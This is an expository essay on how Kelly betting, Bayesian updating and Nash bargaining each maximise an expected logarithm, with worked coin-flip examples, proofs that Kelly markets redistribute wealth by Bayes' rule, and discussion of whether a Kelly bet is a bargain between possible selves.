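# Kelly betting, Bayesian updating and Nash bargaining among subagents

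## What are the three procedures, and what is said to unite them?

Parts of a single agent can disagree. For example, one part of a person may expect the train to be late while another does not, or one may want to work all evening while another wants to play a game. A subagent is a part of an agent with its own beliefs, its own aims, or both. The agent as a whole can still place only one bet or follow one plan, so it needs a way to decide how much influence each subagent gets and how that influence should change as events support some subagents and not others.

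Kelly betting is a gambler's rule for how much to stake. Bayesian updating is the standard rule for revising beliefs in light of evidence. Nash bargaining is a rule from game theory for sharing the gains from an agreement. The three come from separate fields. In *Geometric Rationality*, a sequence of essays on the forum LessWrong, the mathematician Scott Garrabrant (2022) pointed out that each can be seen as maximising an expected logarithm. He suggested that they are more or less the same thing.

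A small example illustrates the betting and the updating. Subagents A and B have 100 dollars each and are waiting for a coin to land. A thinks the probability of heads is 60%, and B thinks it is 10%. (These beliefs come from Garrabrant's essay *Tyranny of the Epistemic Majority*, where two friends at a table hold them.) A subagent's weight is its share of the total influence, so the weights sum to one, and A and B start with a half each. When subagents can trade their weight, it is more natural to call it "wealth".

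### Kelly betting

Suppose a ticket that pays one dollar on heads costs $m$ dollars, and a bettor thinks heads has probability $p$. If $p$ is greater than $m$ the ticket looks cheap, and a Kelly bettor spends the fraction

$$f=\frac{p-m}{1-m}$$

of their wealth on such tickets. If $p$ is less than $m$, they put the fraction $(m-p)/m$ on tails instead. At even odds a ticket costs 50 cents, so A puts 20 dollars on heads and B puts 80 dollars on tails.

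The rule goes back to Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, which imagines a gambler with a private wire: a line that carries the results of ball games before the bookmakers have them, but sometimes garbles them. A gambler who stakes everything on each game has the highest expected fortune and is, sooner or later, certain to go broke. So let the gambler stake a fixed fraction $\ell$ each time at even money. After $W$ wins and $L$ losses the starting money has grown by a factor of $(1+\ell)^W(1-\ell)^L$. If each bet wins with probability $q$, the logarithm of the fortune grows in the long run by

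$$q\log(1+\ell)+(1-q)\log(1-\ell)$$

per bet, and this is highest at $\ell=2q-1$. With A's 60% that makes 20% of the bankroll, as before.

Kelly used the logarithm because the gambler reinvests the winnings, so the gambler's fortune multiplies from bet to bet, and logarithms turn multiplication into addition. He insisted that the logarithm has nothing to do with how the gambler values money. By his account, a gambler who had one dollar a week to bet and could not reinvest the winnings should ignore the logarithm and maximise expected winnings.

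A can also place the same bet by dividing the whole 100 dollars in proportion to A's beliefs, with 60 on heads and 40 on tails. The 40 dollars on tails cancel 40 of the dollars on heads, leaving the same 20 dollars on heads. Much of Garrabrant's argument builds on this way of betting. Kelly showed that dividing the bankroll by one's own probabilities is optimal at any odds the house posts, so long as the house takes no cut.

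### Bayesian updating

Bayes' rule multiplies each weight by the probability that its holder gave to what then happened, and rescales the results so that they sum to one again:

$$w_i'=\frac{w_i\,p_i}{\sum_j w_j\,p_j}$$

If the coin lands heads, A's weight becomes 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 and B's becomes 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. After rescaling, A holds 6/7 of the weight (about 86%) and B holds 1/7.

The sum in the denominator, 0.35, is also the probability that the agent as a whole gave to heads before the flip. It is a linear pool, or weighted arithmetic average, of the subagents' probabilities. With the new weights, the average for the next flip is 37/70, or about 53%. The agent has gone from expecting tails to considering heads slightly more likely, even though neither A nor B has changed its mind about the coin.

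### Nash bargaining

No outcome can settle a conflict between aims the way the coin settles whether A or B had the better forecast. In *Respecting your local preferences*, another of Garrabrant's essays, two-thirds of an agent wants to save the world and one-third wants to play video games. Under a proposed majority rule, the agent would spend all its time saving the world, but the two parts end up Nash bargaining instead.

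To do so they need a disagreement point: what each party gets if they strike no bargain. Write $u_i(x)$ for the utility of outcome $x$ to party $i$, $d_i$ for that party's utility at the disagreement point, and $w_i$ for its bargaining weight. Among the feasible outcomes that leave nobody worse off than disagreement, the Nash bargain is the one that maximises

$$\prod_i \bigl(u_i(x)-d_i\bigr)^{w_i}.$$

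In the simplest version of the video-game problem, each part's utility is its share of the time, and both get nothing if they fail to agree. With weights of 2/3 and 1/3, the product is largest when the world-saving part gets 2/3 of the time. If failure to agree would instead leave the world-saving part with half the time and the other part with none, the bargain gives the world-saving part 5/6 of the time. The weights are the same, but its share rises because it has a better fallback, even though it never uses it.

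The bargain can also do better than a fixed split. Suppose there are five equally common kinds of day, on which work is worth 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 units, while play is worth the same on all of them. If the work part gets 2/3 of every day and the play part gets 1/3, they get 67% of the possible work value and 33% of the possible play value. The Nash bargain assigns the three best kinds of day for work to work and the other two to play, which raises these figures to 80% and 40%. Both parts gain because each gives up the days it values less relative to the other.

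*The Bargaining Problem* (Nash, 1950) derives the product, rather than a sum, from a few conditions on what two rational and equally skilled bargainers would accept. They should never settle on an outcome if another would make both of them better off. If they would choose an outcome from a set of options, they should also choose it from any smaller set of those options that includes it. (This is independence of irrelevant alternatives, not the independence axiom of expected utility theory, which concerns lotteries.) If the options are symmetric between the two parties, they should gain equally. Rescaling either party's utility should not change the outcome they choose, since a utility function only records preferences, and doubling all its numbers leaves those preferences unchanged.

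The proof begins by choosing units so that the outcome with the largest product of gains gives each party a gain of exactly 1. No feasible outcome can then have gains that sum to more than 2. If one did, mixing a small chance of it with the outcome (1, 1) would push the product above 1, and Nash allows such mixtures because the parties can agree on lotteries. The feasible outcomes therefore all lie within a larger, symmetrical set in which gains never sum to more than 2. In that larger set, symmetry and the ban on waste leave only the outcome (1, 1). That outcome is also in the original set, so the parties must choose it there too.

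Nash's version includes a symmetry condition, which gives the parties equal weight. Without it, the remaining conditions allow a family of solutions, one for each choice of exponents. These exponents are the bargaining weights, and the conditions do not determine their values.

In Nash's own example, Bill and Jack barter small possessions without money. Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat in exchange for a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5, a product of 60. The ball is worth 2 to Bill and only 1 to Jack, so giving it away lowers the sum of their gains from 18 to 17. But it raises the product from 56 to 60, so Bill gives it away. Adding up gains would require first deciding whether one of Bill's units is worth as much as one of Jack's. The product rule avoids this comparison, which is its main attraction when the parties share no common measure.

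### The common form

For a positive quantity $f$ that depends on which of several cases $x$ occurs, with probabilities $P(x)$, the ordinary expectation multiplies each value by its probability and adds. The geometric expectation raises each value to the power of its probability and multiplies:

$$\mathbb{G}[f]=\prod_x f(x)^{P(x)}=\exp\Bigl(\sum_x P(x)\ln f(x)\Bigr)$$

The right-hand side is the exponential of the expected logarithm. Since the exponential function is increasing, the option with the highest expected logarithm also has the highest geometric expectation. The geometric expectation has the small advantage of being in dollars, whereas the logarithm of a dollar is hard to interpret.

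Here are some stakes that A might place on heads at even odds, with both averages worked out from A's own beliefs:

| Stake on heads | Wealth if heads | Wealth if tails | Ordinary expectation | Geometric expectation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 20 | 120 | 80 | 104 | 102.0 |
| 40 | 140 | 60 | 108 | 99.8 |
| 100 | 200 | 0 | 120 | 0 |

The ordinary expectation keeps rising with the stake, up to staking everything. The geometric expectation is highest at the Kelly stake. At twice that stake it is already slightly lower than with no bet, and it is zero if there is any chance of ruin.

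Nash bargaining needs almost no rewriting to fit the form. If the weights sum to one, the Nash product is a geometric expectation of the parties' gains, with the weights serving as probabilities. *Tyranny of the Epistemic Majority* interprets the weights as actual probabilities, representing one's uncertainty about which party one is.

Bayesian updating fits less well, and the introduction to *Geometric Rationality* lists it only as "arguably" an example. Before the flip in the coin case, the agent gives probability 0.30 to "A is right and the coin lands heads" and 0.20 to "A is right and it lands tails". The corresponding figures for B are 0.05 and 0.45. Suppose the agent chooses new probabilities to maximise the geometric expectation, under the old ones, of the probability given to the true possibility. With no new evidence, the best choice is to keep the old probabilities. Once the agent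 has seen heads, it must give the tails possibilities zero, so the geometric expectation is zero for every candidate and maximising it gives no way to choose between them.

One can avoid this problem by requiring only that heads get a probability of at least $b$, and then letting $b$ approach 1. At each step (once $b$ is above 0.35), the best choice divides $b$ between the two heads possibilities in the ratio 0.30 to 0.05, or 6 to 1, and in the limit this gives the same result as Bayes' rule. So Bayes' rule can be put in this form, but only by adding the evidence as a constraint and taking a limit, and one could have written the rule down directly.

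Garrabrant concludes from the recurrence that "to a certain extent, there is really only one instance of this pattern," and offers two explanations for it. The first is that the cases are linked, since Kelly betting can model Bayesian updating and can be connected to Nash bargaining. The second is that geometric averaging, the multiplicative counterpart of an ordinary average, is a very simple operation, so one should expect to meet it often. But if the pattern recurs because it is simple, its appearance in three procedures is poor evidence that they are all the same one.

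Procedures that share a form can still give different results. Maximising an expected logarithm requires weights, a quantity to take the logarithm of, and a set of options to choose from. In Kelly betting, the weights are the probabilities of outcomes, the quantity is wealth, and the options are stakes. In Nash bargaining, the weights belong to the parties, the quantity is each party's gain over disagreement, and the options are whatever the parties could jointly do. In the video-game problem, moving the disagreement point shifted the answer from 2/3 to 5/6, although the form and the weights stayed the same. To show that two of the procedures agree in some case, one has to match their weights, quantities and options.

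### Three separate claims

People who say that betting, updating and bargaining are the same may mean any of at least three things.

One claim is about markets. When Kelly bettors bet on an event, wealth moves among them exactly as Bayes' rule moves credence among hypotheses. In the coin example, A has 120 dollars and B has 20 after heads, which is the same 6 to 1 ratio that Bayes' rule gave. *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors* (Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock, 2012) proves the general theorem for yes-or-no events, and *Kelly Betting as Bayesian Model Evaluation* (Beuoy, 2026) restates it for any number of outcomes, with a forecaster's bankroll representing its credibility.

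A different claim concerns a single bettor. Before the coin lands, A has two possible selves, one who will see heads and one who will see tails. Each self's weight in the bargain is the probability A assigns to its outcome. *Tyranny of the Epistemic Majority* argues that A's Kelly bet is what these two selves would agree to by Nash bargaining, if having no money counts as zero for each of them. B takes no part in this bargain, and the two selves share the same beliefs about the coin and differ only in which outcome they see.

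The last claim, that A and B reach the Nash bargain between them by trading with each other, each acting on its own beliefs and aims, would be the most useful to a theory of subagents. Neither of the other claims implies it. The theorem about markets describes who holds the wealth after the coin has landed and involves no bargain. The argument about possible selves does involve a bargain, but not one between A and B. There is also reason to doubt the claim, since the price in a Kelly market is an arithmetic average of beliefs and the Nash product is a geometric average of gains.

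The history helps explain how the claims came to be mixed together. Nash wrote for economists about trade between two people. Six years later, Kelly wrote for communication engineers in the Bell telephone system's journal, and wanted to give Claude Shannon's measure of information a meaning that did not depend on codes. Kelly's paper does not mention bargaining. Economists then studied markets in which every trader values money logarithmically, which makes every trader a Kelly bettor. Beygelzimer and colleagues credit Mark Rubinstein, and David Pennock and Michael Wellman, with earlier work on the pricing rule for such markets. The likeness between betting and updating later became a familiar topic on AI alignment forums. Garrabrant then added Nash bargaining, in essays that pass quickly from one claim to the next.

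### Why a theory of divided minds wants the claim

Markets handle beliefs well. Each subagent stakes wealth on what it expects, and as outcomes come in, the better forecasters gain influence without anyone having to judge them. Markets are less obviously suited to aims, because no outcome shows that a subagent wanted the wrong thing. Bargaining can handle conflicting aims that have no common unit, but Nash's conditions include no rule for changing a party's weight when its forecasts fail. Real subagents, if there are such things, presumably have beliefs and aims that are hard to separate. If trade and bargaining led to the same result, a single mechanism could handle both.

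Kelly betting also gives the same net bet whether a group is treated as several bettors or as one, a property worth keeping in such a theory. At even odds, A bets 20 dollars on heads and B bets 80 on tails, for a net 60 dollars on tails. *Tyranny of the Epistemic Majority* points out that a single bettor with their combined 200 dollars and their average belief, 65% for tails, would also put 60 dollars on tails. If A and B instead each staked everything on the side they thought likelier, their bets would cancel, while the combined bettor would put all 200 dollars on tails. A rule that gives the same answer at every level is very convenient for anyone who thinks that minds have parts and that those parts have parts.

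In *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025) model each subagent as a probability distribution that represents both what it predicts and what it favours. They score each outcome for a subagent by the logarithm of the probability it gave to that outcome. They combine subagents with a log pool, which is a weighted geometric average of the distributions, rescaled to sum to one. They prove that with three or more possible outcomes, some groups of subagents can all do strictly better under the log pool than each would under its own distribution. They also prove that under a linear pool, which is the average that a market of Kelly bettors computes, no group can combine so that some members gain and none lose.

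## Why does Kelly betting redistribute wealth by Bayes' rule?

The claim about markets is the easiest of the three to prove and needs only school algebra. We rewrite the Kelly bet in a more convenient form, find the price at which everyone's bets offset each other, and then calculate how much money each bettor has after the coin lands.

### Spreading wealth in proportion to belief

Suppose a ticket that pays one dollar on heads costs $m$ dollars and a ticket that pays one dollar on tails costs $1-m$ dollars. Buying one of each costs a dollar and pays a dollar whichever way the coin lands, so a pair of tickets is equivalent to a dollar in cash. A bettor can therefore put all their money into tickets without taking more risk than they want.

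Let the bettor have wealth $w$, believe that heads has probability $p$, and spend a fraction $a$ of the money on heads and the rest on tails. They will have $aw/m$ after heads and $(1-a)w/(1-m)$ after tails. Their expected logarithm of wealth is

$$p\ln\frac{aw}{m}+(1-p)\ln\frac{(1-a)w}{1-m}=p\ln a+(1-p)\ln(1-a)+\text{terms without }a.$$

The derivative with respect to $a$ is $p/a-(1-p)/(1-a)$, which is zero at $a=p$, so the best division of the money matches the bettor's own belief. The price appears only in the terms without $a$, so the bettor can ignore it when dividing the money, a result that surprised Kelly.

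The more familiar formula, in which the bettor spends $(p-m)/(1-m)$ of their wealth on heads and keeps the rest as cash, gives the same payoffs. After tails the bettor has only the cash, which is

$$1-\frac{p-m}{1-m}=\frac{1-p}{1-m}$$

of their original wealth. After heads they have this cash plus the winnings, and the total simplifies to $p/m$. Those are the amounts the spreading rule gives. (If $p$ is less than $m$, swap heads and tails.)

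The house must take no cut. Otherwise, a pair of opposite tickets would cost more than it pays out, so buying the pair would no longer be equivalent to holding cash.

### The price at which the bets match

Now let several bettors trade with one another, through an auctioneer who collects the stakes, pays the winners and keeps nothing. Write $w_i$ for bettor $i$'s share of the total wealth and $p_i$ for their probability of heads. Together they spend $\sum_i w_ip_i$ on heads and so hold $\sum_i w_ip_i/m$ heads tickets. If the coin lands heads, the auctioneer owes one dollar on each of these tickets and has exactly the total wealth, which is 1, to pay with. The books therefore balance only if

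$$m=\sum_i w_ip_i.$$

Tails gives the same equation. The price of heads is the wealth-weighted average of the bettors' beliefs, also known as their linear pool.

Beygelzimer and colleagues derive this price slightly less directly, by adding up the net bets of those who think heads is underpriced and those who think it is overpriced. *Condorcet Markets* (2023) calls markets of such bettors "Kelly markets" and treats a market as a function from a list of beliefs to a single belief, the price.

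For A and B, who have half the wealth each, this comes to 35 cents. A price of 50 cents would not work. A would want 40 heads tickets and B would want 160 tails tickets, so B could not find enough people to bet against. At 35 cents, A spends 38.46 dollars on heads and B spends 71.43 dollars on tails, and each gets 109.89 tickets. The two stakes also add up to 109.89 dollars, which is just enough to pay whoever wins.

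### The money after the coin lands

Each bettor's wealth after heads is the number of heads tickets they hold under the spreading rule. Putting in the price gives

$$w_i'=\frac{w_ip_i}{m}=\frac{w_ip_i}{\sum_j w_jp_j},$$

and this is Bayes' rule, with wealth in the place of the weight on a hypothesis. The price takes the place of the denominator, which in Bayes' rule is the overall probability of what happened.

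| In the market | In Bayes' rule | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of wealth before the flip | Prior weight | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Fraction of own wealth placed on heads | Probability given to heads | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Share of wealth after heads | Posterior weight after heads | 6/7 | 1/7 |
| Share of wealth after tails | Posterior weight after tails | 4/13 | 9/13 |

After heads, A has $171.43 and B has $28.57. If they bet again on another flip of the same coin, the price of heads changes only because their shares of the money have changed. The new price is 37/70, or about 53 cents. After tails, A would have $61.54 and B $138.46, and the next price would be about 25 cents.

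Each heads multiplies the ratio of A's wealth to B's by 6, and each tails multiplies it by 4/9. After two heads and one tails, in any order, A has 16 times as much as B.

The argument also works with more than two outcomes, each with its own ticket. Easley, Kolumbus and Tardos (2025), in *Markets with Heterogeneous Agents*, set up such a market with equations of the same form, but use the fraction of wealth that each trader puts on each outcome, whatever the trader's reasons. In any such market, money moves by Bayes' rule applied to these fractions, and the Kelly rule makes the fractions equal to the trader's beliefs. If A had instead put everything on heads and B everything on tails, A would have taken all 200 dollars after a single heads, even though B had thought heads quite possible.

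### Betting with an outside house

In Garrabrant's version of the example, A and B bet with an outside house at even odds instead of with each other. After heads, they have $120 and $20 rather than $171.43 and $28.57, but the ratio is 6 to 1 in both cases.

A Kelly bettor's wealth after heads is $w_ip_i/m$ at whatever price $m$ they face. If everyone faces the same price, $m$ cancels when one bettor's wealth is divided by another's. Wealth therefore moves by Bayes' rule among the Kelly bettors in a market even when some other traders are not Kelly bettors, as Beygelzimer and colleagues noticed in their simulations.

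One can also split the outcome into two bets. Let $\bar p$ be the average belief of A and B, weighted by wealth. Then

$$\frac{w_ip_i}{m}=\frac{w_ip_i}{\bar p}\times\frac{\bar p}{m}.$$

The first factor is what bettor $i$ would have after betting inside the pair at the pair's own price of 35 cents. The second, 0.35/0.50 = 0.7, is the multiplier on the pair's joint fund when it bets against the house and the coin lands heads. The fund then shrinks from 200 dollars to 140, and the internal bet gives A six-sevenths of what is left. So the pair can lose money because it was partly wrong about the coin, while influence still shifts to the member who was less wrong.

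### Marge, and where to draw the boundary

In Garrabrant's essay, the single bettor with 200 dollars whose bet matched the pair's net bet is called Marge. She has no opinion of her own about the coin, but she knows what A and B believe and considers them equally likely to be right, so she gives heads a 35% probability.

Marge lost the 60 dollars she had put on tails in the first flip and has 140 left for the second. Updating by Bayes' rule, she now considers A six times as likely to be right as B, which makes her probability of heads 37/70. She puts 74 dollars on heads and 66 on tails, a net 8 dollars on heads. A now has 120 dollars and bets 24 of them on heads, and B has 20 dollars and bets 16 of them on tails. Their net bet is also 8 dollars on heads.

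Marge's bets match the pair's only if she updates. If she had stuck to 35%, she would have bet 42 dollars on tails while the pair was betting on heads. A and B never revise their own probabilities, but the change in their wealth shifts the pair's combined bet just as updating would.

Any group of Kelly bettors can be replaced by one Kelly bettor who has their total wealth and their wealth-weighted average belief. Both the group and the replacement bet $\sum_i w_ip_i$ on heads, because the replacement's belief is this sum divided by the total wealth. Everyone outside the group therefore faces the same price. The group and the replacement also win the same amount, and if the replacement updates by Bayes' rule, its new belief is again the group's wealth-weighted average. The same argument then applies to the next bet.

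Suppose a subagent C has 200 dollars and assigns heads a probability of 50%. If A, B and C trade, the price of heads is 42.5 cents, and after heads A has 141.18 dollars and B has 23.53. If C trades with Marge instead, the price is the same, and after heads she has 164.71 dollars, the sum of what A and B had. C cannot tell whether it is trading with one Bayesian or two stubborn bettors. We can treat A alone, A and B together, or all three as a single agent, and predict the same bets.

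This freedom depends on the market charging no fees. Suppose the house pays only 95 cents on each winning dollar. If A and B bet separately, A stakes 17.89 dollars on heads and B stakes 79.47 on tails. Their net stake is 61.58 dollars on tails, while Marge would stake only 56.32. After heads, A has 117.00 dollars and B has 20.53, a ratio of 5.7 to 1 instead of the 6 to 1 that Bayes' rule requires. If A and B first trade with each other, without a fee, at the house's price for tails, they need to stake only 56.32 dollars with the house, as Marge does, and the ratio is again 6 to 1. A group behaves like a single Bayesian if its members can trade with each other without fees, but may not if they have to trade through someone who charges them.

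### How far the price can fall behind the best trader

So far nothing has guaranteed that the market price is any good as a forecast. Beygelzimer and colleagues give a guarantee of a relative kind. They measure a forecast by its log loss, the logarithm of one over the probability it gave to what actually happened. Giving 60% to something that happens costs 0.51, and giving it 10% costs 2.30. Let $L$ be the total log loss of the price over a sequence of events and $L_i$ the total log loss of trader $i$. Then

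$$L\le L_i+\ln\frac{1}{w_i}$$

for every trader $i$, where $w_i$ is the trader's starting share of the wealth.

Each event multiplies trader $i$'s wealth by the trader's probability for what happened divided by the market's, so the trader ends the sequence with $w_ie^{L-L_i}$. No trader can have more than the total wealth, which is 1, so $w_ie^{L-L_i} \le 1$. Taking logarithms proves the bound.

In the example, the price implied a 35% probability of heads, for a loss of 1.05, which is 0.54 more than A's loss of 0.51. However long they bet, the price's total loss can never exceed A's by more than $\ln 2$, or about 0.69, because A started with half the money. With 100 traders who start equally rich, the limit is $\ln 100$, or about 4.6, which averages less than 0.005 per event over a thousand events.

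The bound holds for any sequence of outcomes, even one chosen by an adversary. But it compares the price only with the forecasts of traders in the market. If the coin is fair and only A and B are betting, nearly all the money eventually goes to A and the price settles near 60%, because A's forecast is closer to 50% than B's.

Beygelzimer and colleagues also simulated a market of 100 Kelly bettors who started with equal wealth. Each bettor assigned a repeated event a fixed probability, drawn at random between 0 and 1, and the true probability was one half. Over 150 rounds the price followed the observed frequency of the event very closely, although no bettor's belief changed.

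After 15 rounds the event had happened 10 times, and the richest traders were those with beliefs near two-thirds. Plotted against belief, wealth lay almost exactly on a Beta(11, 6) distribution, which is proportional to $p^{10}(1-p)^5$. A Bayesian who started with every probability equally likely would hold this distribution over the event's probability after seeing 10 successes in 15 trials. The simulation illustrates the theorem but is not independent evidence for it, because the betting rule multiplies the wealth of a trader with belief $p$ by $p$ ten times and by $1-p$ five times, apart from the prices, which are the same for everyone.

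The bound is less reassuring when the best trader changes over time. After ten heads in a row, A is about 60 million times as rich as B. If the coin then lands tails every time, B needs 23 tails to overtake A, and for most of that time the price stays close to A's 60%. The market has this weakness because it follows Bayes' rule. Easley and colleagues prove that after a single change in the true probabilities, a Bayesian's losses relative to someone who knew when the change would come can grow in proportion to the length of the sequence.

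They suggest adding a small amount to every hypothesis's weight after each update, with the amount shrinking over time. The extra loss then grows only with the logarithm of the sequence's length, and it stays bounded if no change occurs. In the market, this amounts to a small tax on rich bettors that leaves poor ones with enough money to keep betting. This makes the market a better forecaster in a changing world, but it no longer follows Bayes' rule exactly.

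### Scoring a forecast before the event

In the examples so far, money changes hands only when the coin lands. But many forecasts, such as those for an election or a ball game in progress, change several times before anyone knows the outcome. Beuoy scores such forecasts by making the forecasters trade again at each revision.

In Beuoy's example, Bob and Alice each have $50 and forecast a basketball game at the start of every quarter. The last column gives Bob's share of the wealth, with his tickets valued at the current price.

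| Quarter | Bob's chance of a home win | Alice's chance of a home win | Price | Bob's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 80% | 50% | 65% | 50% |
| Second | 50% | 50% | 50% | 45% |
| Third | 50% | 80% | 66% | 45% |
| Fourth | 80% | 80% | 80% | 41% |

At the first price of 65%, Bob bets 21.43 dollars on the home team. He will have 61.54 dollars if it wins and 28.57 if it loses. When he comes to agree with Alice's 50% a quarter later, his position is worth the average of those two figures, about 45 dollars. Each figure is what Bayes' rule would give him if the game ended that way, so the revised value is an average of two Bayesian answers, weighted by the new price. Philosophers call this way of handling uncertain evidence Jeffrey conditioning.

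By the fourth quarter Bob has lost $9.45 to Alice. Their average log losses would be equal, because both of them said 80% twice and 50% twice. But each time Bob changed his forecast, he moved to a figure that Alice had given a quarter earlier. The Kelly contest rewards her for being earlier, which seems right if Bob was slowly catching up with information she already had.

But the new prices come from Bob and Alice themselves. Once they agree on 80%, all their bets cancel, and Alice keeps her 9.45 dollars even if the home team loses. The contest rewards a forecaster for being first to move to a probability that the others later adopt, and between revisions nothing outside the market tests whether they were right to adopt it. Ordinary Bayesian updating avoids this circularity because its evidence comes from outside.

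Beuoy tested how often each scoring method picked a correct model over an incorrect one in a simulated game, similar to volleyball, in which the first side to reach 100 points and lead by two wins. When the incorrect model overreacted to the last ten points, the Kelly contest picked the correct model in 96.0% of 10,000 games, compared with 73.1% for average log loss and 80.2% for the Brier score, which averages squared errors. But when the sides' true chances of winning a point were 53% and 47% and the incorrect model assumed they were equal, the Kelly contest did worse, at 76.3% compared with 80.5% for both of the others.

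The advantage became clearer when the models kept their winnings from one game to the next. After one game, the Kelly contest was the most accurate method for 50 of the 110 pairs of correct and incorrect models. After five games, it was the most accurate for 98. After 50 games, it lost on only 2 pairs but tied on 47.

Betting and log loss always rank forecasters in the same order if each makes one forecast per event and all start with the same wealth, because final wealth is $w_ie^{L-L_i}$, which then depends on the forecaster only through $L_i$. These results therefore do not show that betting is better than log loss at scoring ordinary forecasts. The two methods differ here because Beuoy's forecasts change during the game, and averaging the scores of all the forecasts ignores their order.

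### What the proof assumes

The proof assumes that everyone places full Kelly bets. When bettors stake less than this, money moves more slowly than Bayes' rule requires, and when they stake more, it moves too fast. The worst mistake is to stake everything on one outcome, because if another outcome occurs, the bettor loses all their money and can't recover.

In *Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics in Economies of Frontier LLM Agents* (Qian, 2026), copies of Claude Opus 4.8 bet against each other for 40 rounds in a market where the winners share the pot. When three agents read the same hidden bit through sensors of different quality, the one with the error-free sensor ended up with at least 99.9% of the wealth in all five runs, roughly as the theory predicts.

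Qian also ran a market in which two of the agents always saw the same signal. In theory these two should have stayed equally rich, but they did so in only two of the four runs that could be scored, and in one of the others one of them ended up with nothing. The agents tended to bet everything on the outcomes they favoured, and random variation in their answers changed their bets even when their information was identical. A single round in which one agent happened to choose differently from the other and lost was therefore enough to eliminate it permanently.

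The proof also assumed that bettors ignore how their own bets move the price. This is reasonable in a large market, but A and B each make up half of theirs. If B bets by the ordinary rule and A allows for its own effect on the price, A maximizes its expected logarithm of wealth by betting as though it gave heads only about a 36% chance. The price of heads drops to 23 cents, and after heads A is only 3.6 times as rich as B. A is as confident as before but buys fewer tickets to avoid driving up the price, as any large buyer might. A theory with a handful of large subagents therefore needs a reason why they would not do this.

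Beliefs must also stay fixed while the bettors trade, though the bound on log loss still holds if they change from one event to the next. A must not see the price of 35 cents, conclude that B might know something, and lower its own 60%. Beygelzimer and colleagues point to theorems in economics on which fully rational traders would give the price so much weight that they would not trade at all. People do trade in practice, though perhaps they should give the price more weight. In one online prediction contest, the plain average of all the forecasts beat 99.7% of the participants.

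Finally, someone has to be able to determine which tickets won. Coin tosses and games have observable results, but a person who turned down a job may never find out whether it would have made them happy. A market can set a price on that kind of question but can never pay out on it, so the subagents that were right gain no wealth.

### Is it only a relabelling?

A sceptic could accept the proof and still be unimpressed, because replacing "prior" with "wealth" and "overall probability" with "price" in Bayes' rule gives the theorem. Many quantities that have nothing to do with reasoning also grow in proportion to some score and are then rescaled to a fixed total.

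Natural selection is the standard example of a process that has the same mathematical form as Bayesian updating but isn't necessarily inference. *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models* (Shalizi, 2009) shows that Bayesian updating follows the replicator equation, in which each type in a population grows in proportion to its fitness. *Evolution as a Process of Causal Inference* (2026) makes the general point that many systems have the form of this equation without being instances of inference.

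The objection is right about the form, but the market theorem also derives the match with Bayes' rule from the bettors' own choices. No bettor applies Bayes' rule; each tries only to make their own wealth grow, and needs to know nothing about the others except the price. The fraction of wealth they stake on an outcome equals their probability for it because that stake makes their wealth grow fastest. Fitness in the beetle example is a likelihood only because we decide to call it one. The equality between stake and probability is more than a relabelling because it can fail, as it did when A allowed for its effect on the price.

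This means a mind made of subagents could update correctly without any part of it holding the full list of hypotheses, comparing their records or doing the division in Bayes' rule. The algebra can't establish whether any real mind works this way.

The bound on log loss adds less than it may seem to, because it holds just as well for a single Bayesian with several hypotheses and no money. Beygelzimer and colleagues describe it as a well-known theorem from learning theory. The market makes the proof easier to remember, since the proof relies on the fact that no participant can own more than the market's total wealth.

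The market also doesn't supply new hypotheses. Shalizi compares updating to selection without variation, which can favour what is already in the population but cannot produce anything new. A market of A and B will never produce a trader who gives heads 80%, however often the coin lands heads. If the true probability is 80%, the price will settle near 60% and stay there until someone with a better estimate joins with money to bet.

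Easley and colleagues show how costly this can be for Bayesians with a fixed list of models who trade against other kinds of learner. By the argument about Marge, such a Bayesian is interchangeable with a team of stubborn bettors, one for each model, so the results also apply to teams like A and B. In one simulation, an event had a true probability of 70%, and the Bayesian considered only 80%, 90% and 30%. Its rival used a simpler trial-and-error method but had 70% on its list. For the first 10,000 rounds, the Bayesian held half the wealth about half the time, but over a million rounds nearly all the money went to the rival. Easley and colleagues prove that this happens however small the error in the Bayesian's best model, though it takes longer when the error is smaller.

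The starting weights are still arbitrary. A Bayesian needs a prior and a market needs an initial distribution of wealth, but neither procedure determines what it should be. Moving to the market also loses a little clarity, because a prior has a definite meaning, which is how likely one thinks a hypothesis is to be true. A subagent's starting wealth could mean the same thing, as it does when Marge divides her trust equally between A and B, but it could also come from habit or from how loudly the subagent complains when it does not get its way. The equations would shift the wealth by the same factors in each case, but the result would be what the evidence supports only if the starting wealth reflected how likely Marge thought each hypothesis was.

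## In what sense is a Kelly bet a Nash bargain?

In the market proof, each bettor looks at the price and divides its own money without bargaining, and Bayes' rule follows from the payouts. Bargaining comes in only when we look inside a single bettor. We therefore consider A alone, which has 100 dollars, believes heads has a 60% chance and can bet at even odds.

### Two selves divide the money

If A stakes $x$ dollars on heads, the possible self who sees heads will have $h=100+x$ dollars and the one who sees tails will have $t=100-x$. Call them heads-self and tails-self. Their bargaining weights are 0.6 and 0.4, the chances A gives each of them of existing. Suppose that each values money in direct proportion to the amount, and that each has no money if they fail to agree. Nash bargaining then picks the stake that maximises

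$$(h-0)^{0.6}\,(t-0)^{0.4}.$$

This expression is also the geometric expectation of A's wealth, so the Nash bargain and the Kelly bet maximise the same quantity over the same stakes and must agree. Setting the derivative of its logarithm to zero gives $0.6/(100+x)=0.4/(100-x)$, so $x=20$.

The selves are splitting a fixed sum, because at even odds $h+t=200$ whatever A stakes. Moving a small amount $\varepsilon$ from tails-self to heads-self changes the logarithm of the product by about $\varepsilon(0.6/h-0.4/t)$. At the best split this change is zero, so $h$ and $t$ are in the ratio 6 to 4, or 120 dollars and 80. Parties who split a fixed total, value it linearly and get nothing without a deal always receive shares equal to their weights. At other prices, provided the house takes no cut, the selves split A's spending the same way, putting 60 dollars on heads tickets and 40 on tails tickets.

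Kelly justified the logarithm by assuming that winnings are reinvested, but the bargaining argument supports it even when they are not. Kelly considered a gambler who can bet one dollar a week and cannot reinvest his winnings. With a 60% chance of heads at even odds, that gambler should bet the whole dollar on heads every week. If the dollar is all the two selves have to divide, they would instead agree to stake 20 cents on heads, because their bargain doesn't depend on later bets.

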